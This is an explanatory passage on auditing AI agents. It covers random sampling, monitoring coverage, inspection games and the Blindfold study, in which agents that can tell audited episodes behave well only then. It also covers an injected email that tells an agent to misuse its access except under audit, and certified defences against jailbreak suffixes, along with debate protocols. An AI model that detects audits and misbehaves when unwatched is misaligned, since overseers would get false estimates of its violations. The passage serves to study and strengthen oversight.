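All this assumes that the draw is random. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) examines a case where AI agents made the draw themselves. Each agent handled one customer request without seeing the others, and had to send about 1% or 0.5% of requests to human review at random, regardless of content. According to the title, inputs that the agents share or that follow a pattern undermine this kind of choice. If every agent reasons in the same way from similar inputs, the picks may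 cluster or follow the pattern, and some kinds of request may hardly ever go to review. It is safer to make the draw with ordinary software that uses a random number generator.

The sample must also be drawn from all of the AI's actions, because an action outside the pool is never audited, however high the audit rate is inside it. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, found for METR that in July OpenAI was not monitoring any of its reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI reports that it now monitors all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

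Coverage figures are averages too. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports METR's estimates that 99.2% of internal traffic from OpenAI's coding agents was eligible for monitoring, compared with roughly 75% to 94% for agents that used OpenAI's strongest models through a programming interface. If a violation always occurs in the uncovered traffic, monitoring will always miss it, however small that share of traffic is.

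### Announcing the rate and hiding the draw

It may seem wise for an auditor to keep everything secret, including how often it checks. Game theory suggests otherwise. Let *G* be what a cheater gains from a violation that escapes, and *L* what the cheater loses if the auditor catches it. Cheating pays on average only if

(1 − ε) × *G* > ε × *L*,

that is, if the audit rate is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). With a gain of 1 and a loss of 4, the threshold is 20%.

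An auditor that can't commit to a rate can't deter all cheating. Suppose it audits 21% of actions and nobody cheats. Each audit then costs money and finds nothing, so the auditor is tempted to do fewer. The other side expects this and starts cheating again. In equilibrium, the auditor checks 20% of actions and the other side still cheats some of the time.

An auditor can avoid this by publicly committing to a 21% audit rate that it can't quietly abandon, because the inspectee then does best to comply. Michael Maschler worked out this idea, *inspector leadership*, in 1966, and von Stengel extends it to several violations. In von Stengel's model, the inspector uses the same inspection probabilities as before but does better, because the inspectee obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain. The inspectee is no worse off. Once the inspections run out, the inspectee breaks the rules at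 every remaining opportunity. This is a reason to audit at a constant rate rather than use a fixed number of audits.

The inspector must prove its commitment, so Maschler's inspector uses a roulette wheel or another device whose odds the inspectee can verify. Each result must stay secret until the inspectee has acted.

It is unclear how well audits deter AI agents. A model may not weigh gains against losses, and if it does, developers may not know what it would count as a loss. The audit rate needed for deterrence also rises as the gain from a violation grows relative to the potential loss. If a violation is worth 99 times what the cheater stands to lose, only an audit rate above 99% deters it. Sampling is therefore weak at both detecting and deterring a single irreversible act with a large payoff.

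### Why heavier penalties can reduce audits instead of violations

Raising the penalty lowers the threshold, but *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can help less than expected when the auditor also responds to incentives. In the paper's model, training rewards a *solver*, which answers questions, and an *auditor*, which decides whether to check the answers.

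Let *T* be the extra reward the solver gets from misbehaving, for instance from a persuasive wrong answer, and let *P* be the difference between its reward for passing an audit and its reward for failing one. The solver is indifferent between behaving and misbehaving when

audit rate = *T*/*P*.

The auditor gets a reward *C* for each violation it catches, pays *F* for each false alarm, and pays *A* for each audit. It is indifferent between auditing and not auditing when

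share of good answers = (*C* − *A*)/(*C* + *F*).

The only equilibrium in which both sides mix their behaviour is the one where both equations hold. The solver's penalty *P* appears only in the equation for the audit rate. With *T* = 1, raising *P* from 5 to 20 lowers the audit rate from 20% to 5%. If *C* = 10, *F* = 2 and *A* = 1, the share of good answers stays at 75%. To reduce violations, the designer has to change the auditor's payoffs. For example, cutting the cost of an audit from 1 to 0.4 raises the share of good answers to 80%.

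Trained models may never reach this equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the two models generally don't move towards it, because each adjusts gradually to what the other is doing. They therefore had a third program change the rewards throughout training. With Qwen2.5-7B, this method reduced made-up content in answers to programming problems by up to 52% compared with the best alternatives they tried. On another coding benchmark, the reduction was 32% compared with training on a fixed right-or-wrong reward. These results support changing the rewards over time but don't test whether the two equations describe real models.

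*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) concludes that heavier penalties and cheaper audits can only help, which seems to contradict Agarwal and colleagues' result. The two results are compatible because they differ on whether the auditor can commit to its audit rates in advance. In Das and colleagues' model it does, so it can't respond to good behaviour by checking less. A company that fixes its audit rate by policy is closer to this model, while one that trims its audit budget after a quarter with few problems is closer to Agarwal and colleagues'.

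### Different rates for different claims

A uniform rate is best when every violation does the same harm, which is rarely the case. Das and colleagues study people who may exaggerate a claim, such as applicants for a benefit with a limit on savings. A false claim stops paying on average when the audit rate for that claim reaches

payment/penalty.

In Virginia, for example, drivers who are caught evading a toll owe the toll plus a fee of up to $100. With the full fee, checking about 5% of drivers removes the expected gain from evading a $5 toll, but a $20 toll requires checking about 17%. By the same reasoning, an auditor of AI agents should check a request to transfer money more often than a request to rename a file.

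At the threshold audit rate, an agent gains as much from cheating as from honesty, and Das and colleagues assume that agents then do whatever is worst for the auditor. The auditor therefore has to audit at a rate slightly above the threshold. In some cases no exact optimum exists, because any rate above the threshold could be lowered slightly and still work.

Das and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an auditor gains no advantage by looking at all the claims before setting its audit rates. One assumption is that no single agent can noticeably change the overall pattern of claims. This is reasonable for a benefits office with thousands of applicants, but less so for a company whose agents are all copies of one model, since they may all change their behaviour at once.

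Cheaters may also have several ways to manipulate a decision. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) assigns a separate audit rate to each type of information that an agent can falsify, and studies how to divide the auditing among them. Finding the best division becomes computationally hard only when one method of cheating affects several types of information.

### When the agent can tell which actions the auditor will check

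Developers also use random audits to estimate how often an agent breaks a rule. If an auditor checks a random 20% of 1,000 episodes and finds ten violations, the natural estimate is 50 violations in all, or 5% of episodes. This method works even if the agent is hostile, as long as the agent behaves the same way whether or not the auditor has picked the episode.

Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026), in *Blindfold*, calculate what happens when the agent can partly tell. Let *v*₁ be the share of audited episodes with a violation, and *v*₀ the share of the others. The estimate is *v*₁ on average, but the true rate is

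ε × *v*₁ + (1 − ε) × *v*₀,

so the estimate is too low by

(1 − ε) × (*v*₀ − *v*₁).

An agent can behave differently in the two kinds of episode only as far as it can distinguish them. Let *D* be the total variation distance between what the agent sees, before it acts, in audited and in unaudited episodes. The difference *v*₀ − *v*₁ can't exceed *D*, so the estimate is too low by at most

(1 − ε) × *D*.

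*D* measures how well the agent can tell when the monitor is checking, though Xu used the same distance to measure how well a monitor can tell good behaviour from bad. Even a small *D* matters when violations are rare. With an audit rate of 5% and a *D* of 0.1, an estimated violation rate of 1% is compatible with a true rate of 10.5%.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a simulation of 500 episodes and an audit rate of 20%. They told a scripted agent, not a language model, in advance whether each episode would be audited. The agent broke the rule in 79.2% of episodes, all of them unaudited. The audit's estimate of the violation rate was 0.0%, with an upper limit of 6.1% at 95% confidence. The true rate was close to 80%, the maximum the formula allows here.

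### Why more audits don't solve the problem

Raising the audit rate brings the estimate closer to the truth, but slowly. If the agent can always tell which actions will be audited, keeping the error within five percentage points requires an audit rate of at least 95%, which leaves little reason to sample instead of auditing every action.

The stated margin of error causes a further problem because it shrinks faster than the bias. With few audits, the margin is wide enough that the upper limit may still lie above the true rate despite the bias. With more audits, the upper limit moves closer to the biased estimate and can fall below the true rate. Zhu and colleagues tested this by repeatedly drawing episodes from a set of real results. The upper limit became unreliable after about 4,900 episodes at an audit rate of 5%, and after about 1,600 at 20%. Raising the rate to 50% made little further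 difference.

The audited episodes can't reveal the error either, since they look the same whether the agent behaves well everywhere or only when it is audited. If the designer can guarantee in advance that *D* is below some value, adding (1 − ε) times that value to the upper limit makes the limit valid again. Zhu and colleagues prove that no better correction is possible from the audited results alone. But none of the systems they tested had such a guarantee.

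The more practical remedy is to keep the draw secret until the agent has committed to an action. The simplest way is to audit after the action, when the agent can no longer change it. However, the auditor then can't block the action, and auditing afterward isn't always possible, for example when privacy rules forbid storing the data the auditor would need. If the audit has to come first, a separate draw for each action prevents the agent from using earlier audits to predict the next one. The audit then measures violations per action, which an agent could lower by adding harmless actions. Multiplying this rate by the average number of actions per episode corrects for the added actions.

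Keeping the sample secret matters for deterrence as well as for estimates. Zhu and colleagues cite Gans and Holden (2026), who show that random oversight deters a self-interested agent only if the agent can't find out before it acts which actions will be checked.

### What Zhu and colleagues found with real models

Zhu and colleagues also ran experiments in which a malicious email contained instructions for a language model agent to misuse its access, but to refrain in audited episodes. They told the agent which episodes were being audited. On 136 tasks where GPT-4.1 mini had proved vulnerable, the attack succeeded in 67.6% of unaudited episodes and 54.4% of audited ones. Over the full set of 560 tasks, the rates were 22.1% and 14.6%.

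The agent could tell the two kinds of episode apart perfectly, so the difference could in theory have been far larger than 7.5 points. Even so, it was large enough to make the audit unreliable. In simulations based on these results, with 4,000 episodes and an audit rate of 20%, the upper limit was above the unaudited violation rate in only 0.7% of runs, compared with 99.3% when the agent got no sign of the audits.

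A live run of 4,000 episodes had a similar result, with an actual violation rate of 20.5%, above the upper limit of 19.0%. This comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the data. Their preregistered test produced only the second-strongest of its possible results.

These experiments don't show that a real model will look for signs of an audit and exploit them on its own. Even when the email didn't mention audits, the attack succeeded less often in audited episodes (75.7%) than in unaudited ones (83.1%), but after correction for the number of tests, chance could explain the difference. Only two of the four models the researchers screened were vulnerable enough to test, and both were small and old by late 2026. Each episode started afresh, so the experiments couldn't show whether an agent with a memory would learn to tell when the auditor was checking.

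## Election audits and checkable proofs, where reading a little is enough

A random audit could check any of an agent's actions, but it will usually miss a violation that happens only once. Some other methods that check a small part of the evidence do much better. Officials can confirm an election from a few dozen ballots out of millions, and a computer can reject a false proof after reading a few of its symbols. These methods limit the chance that any false claim will pass, however it was constructed, but only when the evidence is in a suitable form.

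### Risk-limiting election audits

A *risk-limiting audit* checks a machine count of votes against the paper ballots. Auditors read randomly chosen ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If they never find it, they count every ballot by hand, and the hand count replaces the reported result. The *risk limit* is the largest chance that the audit stops before a full count when the reported winner lost. This limit holds whatever caused the error, including fraud (Lindeman and Stark, 2012, *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*), so it caps the worst-case pass rate.

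The sample size depends on the margin. In a *comparison audit*, auditors compare their own reading of each ballot with the machine's record of it. Let *m* be the winner's lead in votes divided by the number of ballots cast. For a risk limit of 10%, the audit can stop after *n* ballots if

*n* ≥ [4.8 + 1.4 × (*o*₁ + 5*o*₂ − 0.6*u*₁ − 4.4*u*₂)] / *m*.

Here *o*₁ and *o*₂ are the numbers of sampled ballots on which the machine overstated the winner's lead by one vote and by two votes, and *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the corresponding numbers for understatements. If the sample contains no errors, the audit needs 4.8/*m* ballots, which is 48 for a 10% margin and 480 for a 1% margin. At a 10% margin, each one-vote overstatement adds 14 ballots to the audit, and each loser's vote that the machine gave to the winner adds 70.

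An audit can detect a wrong result from a small random sample because misreading one ballot changes the lead by at most two votes. If the reported winner led by 10% but actually lost, at least 5% of the ballots must have been misread. The chance that 48 random ballots include none of them is at most 0.95⁴⁸, or 8.5%. At a 1% margin, at least 0.5% of the ballots must have been misread, and 480 random ballots miss them all at most 9.0% of the time. These chances don't depend on the number of ballots cast, so a large state needs no larger a sample than a town with the same margin.

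Under the general formula in *Auditing Indian Elections* (2019), tightening the risk limit from 10% to 1% only doubles the sample, to about 96 and 957 ballots for the two margins.

Many voting machines don't record how they read each ballot. In that case, auditors can use a *ballot-polling audit*, which uses only the votes in the sample. For BRAVO, a well-known method of this kind, *DiffSum* (2015) gives the approximate sample size as 2 × ln(1/α)/*m*², where α is the risk limit.

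| Margin | Share of ballots that must be wrong if the reported winner lost | Comparison audit | Ballot-polling audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 48 ballots | about 460 ballots |
| 1% | 0.5% | 480 ballots | about 46,000 ballots |

The margin matters much more in a polling audit than in a comparison audit because a polling audit has to distinguish a narrow lead from random variation in the sample, while a comparison audit looks for errors that should be very rare. Later polling methods have somewhat reduced the number of draws needed. For Florida's 1.24% margin in the 2016 presidential election, *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020) calculates that its method needs 46,563 draws for a 90% chance of finishing in one round, compared with 65,051 for BRAVO.

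### What the election guarantee needs

The ballots and the machine's records must be final before auditors randomly choose which ballots to check. Lindeman and Stark describe how Merced County, California, did this when it audited its November 2011 election. A student's software read images of all 7,120 ballots, and the auditors posted its readings online so that anyone could check that the readings did not change later. Four people then each chose two digits of the number that started the random draw. The auditors checked 198 ballots by hand, found no discrepancies, and stopped.

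The paper ballots must also be trustworthy. If someone has replaced ballots, even a perfect hand count can confirm the wrong winner. *Auditing Elections*, a set of university course notes, calls an audit of untrustworthy paper "security theater". Officials therefore have to check seals, custody records and ballot totals separately.

The auditors also need to know how many ballots exist, so that none are left out of the draw. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) considers elections in which officials know this number only within bounds. With one standard comparison method, the audit can finish only if the upper bound exceeds the machine's total by less than a fifth of the margin, which is 2% for a 10% margin.

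An agent's log can meet all these conditions and still not suit this kind of audit, because a single action can do serious harm. Sampling works for elections because auditors only need to catch errors when there are enough of them to change the result.

### Proofs that a checker reads in a few places

A prover can rewrite a mathematical proof so that reading a few random parts of it is likely to expose an error. Without this rewriting, a single false step can ruin the proof, and a small sample could easily miss it.

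The *PCP theorem* (short for "probabilistically checkable proof") dates from 1992. It covers any claim with a proof that a computer can check in a time that grows as a fixed power of the claim's length. The prover can rewrite such a proof in a longer form that a checker can test by reading a few randomly chosen places, and the number of places stays the same however long the proof is. The checker always accepts a correct proof. If the claim is false, the checker rejects it with probability at least ½ whatever the prover writes, a property called *soundness*. Seven independent checks lower the chance of accepting a false claim to below 1%.

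The *Hadamard code*, a simple way of encoding a message of 0s and 1s, shows the main idea. For every possible subset of the message's bits, the encoding records a 1 if the subset contains an odd number of 1s and a 0 if it contains an even number. These are the encodings of all the two-bit messages:

| Message | No bits | First bit | Second bit | Both bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
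| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Any two rows disagree in exactly half of the four places, and the same is true for messages of any length. If two messages differ in, say, their fifth bit, each subset that leaves out that bit can be paired with the same subset plus that bit. Adding the bit changes the recorded value for only one of the messages, so the two encodings agree on one subset in each pair and disagree on the other.

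A checker who knows the correct message can therefore expose a false one with probability ½ by reading one random place. With seven reads, the checker misses it with probability 1/128, or 0.8%. This holds even if the messages differ in only one bit out of a million.

Normally the checker has only the rules that a correct message must obey. Suppose there are a thousand rules, such as "bits 3, 8 and 20 contain an even number of 1s". The checker picks a random subset of the rules and adds them to get a single rule about one subset of bits. The encoding records the value for that subset in one place. If the message breaks any of the thousand rules, the combined rule fails with probability ½, by the same pairing argument. General proofs also need rules that multiply bits, so their encodings have to cover products of bits too.

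### Why the encoding itself needs a test

The figure of ½ applies to valid encodings, but a cheater can write a string that encodes no message. In the two-bit example, the string 0, 1, 1, 1 implies that each bit is 1 and that the two bits together contain an odd number of 1s, which is impossible. A checker who asked about the three subsets separately could get the answer it wanted each time, even though no message could meet all three demands.

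The checker therefore also tests whether the string is close to a valid encoding. It picks two random subsets of bits and forms a third from the bits that are in exactly one of them. In a valid encoding, the value for the third subset is the sum of the values for the other two, with 1 + 1 counted as 0. The string 0, 1, 1, 1 fails this test when one subset contains only the first bit and the other only the second. If a string differs from every valid encoding in at least 10% of places, it fails each test with a probability of at least 10%, so 44 tests, which take 132 reads, catch it 99% of the time.

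A few reads can't show that the encoding is perfect, because they would probably miss a single altered place. When the checker needs a value, it therefore reads two places whose values add up to it, instead of reading it directly. Each of the two places is random on its own, so if 1% of the places are wrong, the checker gets a wrong value at most 2% of the time, even if the cheater altered exactly the places that matter most.

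The Hadamard code is far too long for practical use, because it has one bit for every subset of the message's bits, and a 100-bit message has about 10³⁰ subsets. The PCP theorem relies on encodings whose length grows much more slowly. But in every version, the prover has to rewrite the proof so that any error spreads through it, and has to fix the whole text before the checker chooses where to read. Without the rewriting, an error can be confined to a small part of the proof, and spot checks can miss it as easily as they would in a log.

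### Majority votes over narrow strips of a picture

Another approach is to read all the evidence in many small pieces and combine the verdicts so that a few corrupted pieces can't decide the result. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses this approach to protect image classifiers from patches, such as a sticker on a stop sign. The classifier processes one vertical band of the picture at a time, with the rest blanked out. It does this for a band starting at every column, and the final label is the one with the most votes.

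A patch *m* columns wide can touch at most

*m* + *b* − 1

bands of width *b*. Each of these bands can at worst take one vote from the leading label and give one to a rival. No patch of that size can therefore change the result if the leader is ahead by more than 2 × (*m* + *b* − 1) votes. The pictures in the CIFAR-10 collection are 32 columns wide, so there are 32 bands. A patch five columns wide touches at most eight bands of width four, and a lead of more than 16 votes is safe. The attacker can know everything about the classifier and still not overturn such a lead.

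With these settings, the classifier labelled 83.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and 57.6% were both correct and guaranteed against any five-by-five patch. The best earlier method guaranteed 30.3%. On the larger ImageNet pictures, with a patch of 42 by 42 pixels, the figures were only 44.6% and 13.9%. The newer method also must run the classifier once per band, so a CIFAR-10 picture takes 32 runs.

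The guarantee covers only the kind of tampering the method assumes. A universal perturbation changes the whole picture, so it affects every band. Levine and Feizi state that their method guarantees nothing against such changes. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) adds that assumptions about the size and position of patches often fail in practice, for example in medical images with several irregular flaws.

Later defences guarantee much more. *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) credits Smoothed ViT, which pairs the voting method with a newer type of network, with stronger guarantees and less computation. PatchCleanser covers parts of the picture with masks, in two rounds, to remove the patch's effect. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), PatchCleanser labelled 83.9% of ImageNet pictures correctly and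 guaranteed a correct label for 62.1% against a patch covering 2% of the picture. Both approaches are still in use, and *MRCert* (2026) compares its method with one recent defence of each type.

Majority voting also requires the evidence for the right answer to be spread across the input. Most bands of a picture of a horse contain some sign of the horse, but a dangerous paragraph in a long document appears in only a few windows, and the harmless windows would outvote them. Text filters therefore usually flag a document if any window looks harmful, which requires a different kind of guarantee.

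### Erase-and-check for prompts

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposed *erase-and-check*, a defence against text added to a prompt, such as the universal suffixes of 2023. A safety filter checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to *d* tokens. The system rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version.

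If an attacker adds at most *d* tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the shortened versions that erase-and-check tests is exactly the original request, so the system catches the altered request whenever the filter would have caught the original. Measuring the filter on unaltered requests therefore gives a minimum detection rate for any such attack. One filter, built on the language model Llama 2, recognised 92% of the unaltered harmful requests in a test set, so the system is guaranteed to catch at least 92% of those requests with any suffix of up to *d* tokens. A small classifier trained for the task recognised all 120 of its test requests. Without erase-and-check, the same classifier missed every harmful request once 20 well-chosen tokens were added.

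The two systems also passed at least 97% and 98% of harmless prompts, respectively, when they erased up to 20 tokens from the end. However, the Llama 2 filter flagged more harmless prompts when it checked more versions of each prompt, as text filters do when they check more windows.

The number of versions depends on where the attacker may add tokens. This table gives the number for a 20-token prompt that includes up to six tokens added by the attacker.

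| Where the added tokens may be | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 7 |
| In one block anywhere | 106 |
| Scattered anywhere | 60,460 |

For scattered tokens, the small classifier averaged 0.32 seconds per prompt with a limit of two tokens and 28 seconds with a limit of six. To save time, the researchers also tried checking a random 30% of the shortened versions. This caught over 90% of the attacks they generated. It has no such guarantee, though, because the version identical to the original request has only a 30% chance of being in the sample.

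Erase-and-check doesn't protect against an attacker who rewords the request, because erasing can't restore the original. It also can't help with a request that the filter would miss even in its plain form.

Other defences change or remove parts of a prompt at random and combine the results. SmoothLLM, an early example, alters random characters. Its guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this assumption rarely holds and that attack success rates instead fell gradually as more characters changed, so it proposes a weaker guarantee based on measured success rates. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of smoothing defences in general.

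*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) classifies many random selections of a prompt's tokens and describes a trade-off in how many to keep. Suppose an attacker has changed five of 100 tokens. A random selection of 10 tokens avoids all five changes 58% of the time, but 10 tokens may be too few to understand the request. A selection of 50 is much easier to understand but avoids all five changes only 3% of the time. Keeping all 100 gives no guarantee, because the protection comes from using partial views, most of which exclude the attacker's text.

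### Debates in which a judge checks one step

The PCP theorem could in principle apply to an AI's work when the task is precise, such as running a known program. But whether a contract is fair or a study is sound depends on human judgement, which nobody can write down as a program. Human judgement is a black box, meaning that it gives answers but nobody can inspect its workings. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the theorem is false for computations that can consult a black box.

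Their alternative uses a second AI to find the error. One model, A, writes out every step of its work. Its opponent, B, picks out a step as wrong, and a human judge checks only that step, however long the work is. If B can't point to a wrong step, A wins. A competent opponent can show the judge a single false step that a random sample would probably miss.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a judge needs to read only log₂(*s*) + 3 bits for a computation made of *s* simple operations. With about a million operations, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which operation B disputes, then three more for its result and its two inputs. This version assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

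The 2023 method works with less powerful debaters, but B must be able to find an error and have a reason to report it. A must be able to write out an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. Both models must also predict human judgement very accurately.

Human judgement is also inconsistent, and small differences can add up over a long argument. The 2023 paper therefore assumes that if the probability of each judgement shifts by a small amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most *K* times that amount. The number of human judgements needed then grows with *K*² but stays constant as the argument gets longer. With *K* = 1, the published protocol needs about 20 million samples of human opinion on the disputed step. The protocol's constants were chosen to make the proof work, so a practical version would need a test that takes far fewer samples.

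The human judge takes part only in training. When people use the trained system, they trust A's answer unless B objects, so the protection depends entirely on B.

### When neither side can find the error

A dishonest debater can exploit the requirement that B find the error. For example, A might falsely claim that a very large number is prime, divide all the smaller numbers into ranges, and claim that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both models know from a fast test that the number is not prime, so at least one of the claims about the ranges must be false. But B can't say which one without finding a factor, which can take far too long. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and it also appeared in earlier experiments with debate.

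*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes B's task to deal with this. B gives a probability that each claim is true, instead of having to find the false one. A then has to choose a claim where B's probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If one of 100 claims is false and neither side knows which, B can give each a 99% chance of being true. A can't reliably pick one where B is far off, so A gains very little from the trick.

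The researchers proved that B can counter a dishonest A with a modest multiple of A's computing effort. An honest A can win only if it can answer every smaller claim correctly and the argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the claims change the conclusion only slightly. A conclusion that two-thirds of studies support is fairly stable, because it still holds if a sixth of all the studies turn out to be flawed. A chain of reasoning that fails if any one link fails becomes much less stable as it grows longer. The method rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, which is safer than accepting incorrect ones.

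The definition of stability was hard to get right, and an earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because of it. The July 2026 version corrects the error. The guarantee may also require a lot of work from B. An honest A is guaranteed an average reward of only 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of rounds and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is. For ρ = 4, as in the example of the studies, and five rounds, that is 1/4,096. B's estimates have to be more precise than this to keep a dishonest A from earning as much, and B's work grows with the square of the precision.

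### Checking a single AI without an opponent

Debate also assumes that the two models are equally able and that one of them is truthful. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that either assumption is realistic. In *How to Avoid Debate*, they designed methods with a single untrusted model, which answers a checker's questions about its work. The work may rely on many human judgements, but the checker itself requests only a few of them.

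The main method applies if the final answer stays the same when up to a share ε of the judgements are wrong. A false final answer then requires more than that share of wrong judgements, so the checker can find one with a random sample whose size is roughly proportional to 1/ε. Election audits use the same reasoning, with the margin in place of ε. The model must still prove that it used the judgements correctly, and the checker verifies this with methods related to the PCP theorem.

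Developers can make some tasks tolerant of errors by adding redundancy, such as by asking several people each question and using the majority answer. A review of 500 studies might also keep the same conclusion if a few of its assessments were wrong. But Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no such method works for every computation. If the result depends on every judgement being right, the checker has to check them all. A security review of a large program is close to this case, because one missed backdoor can make the verdict wrong.
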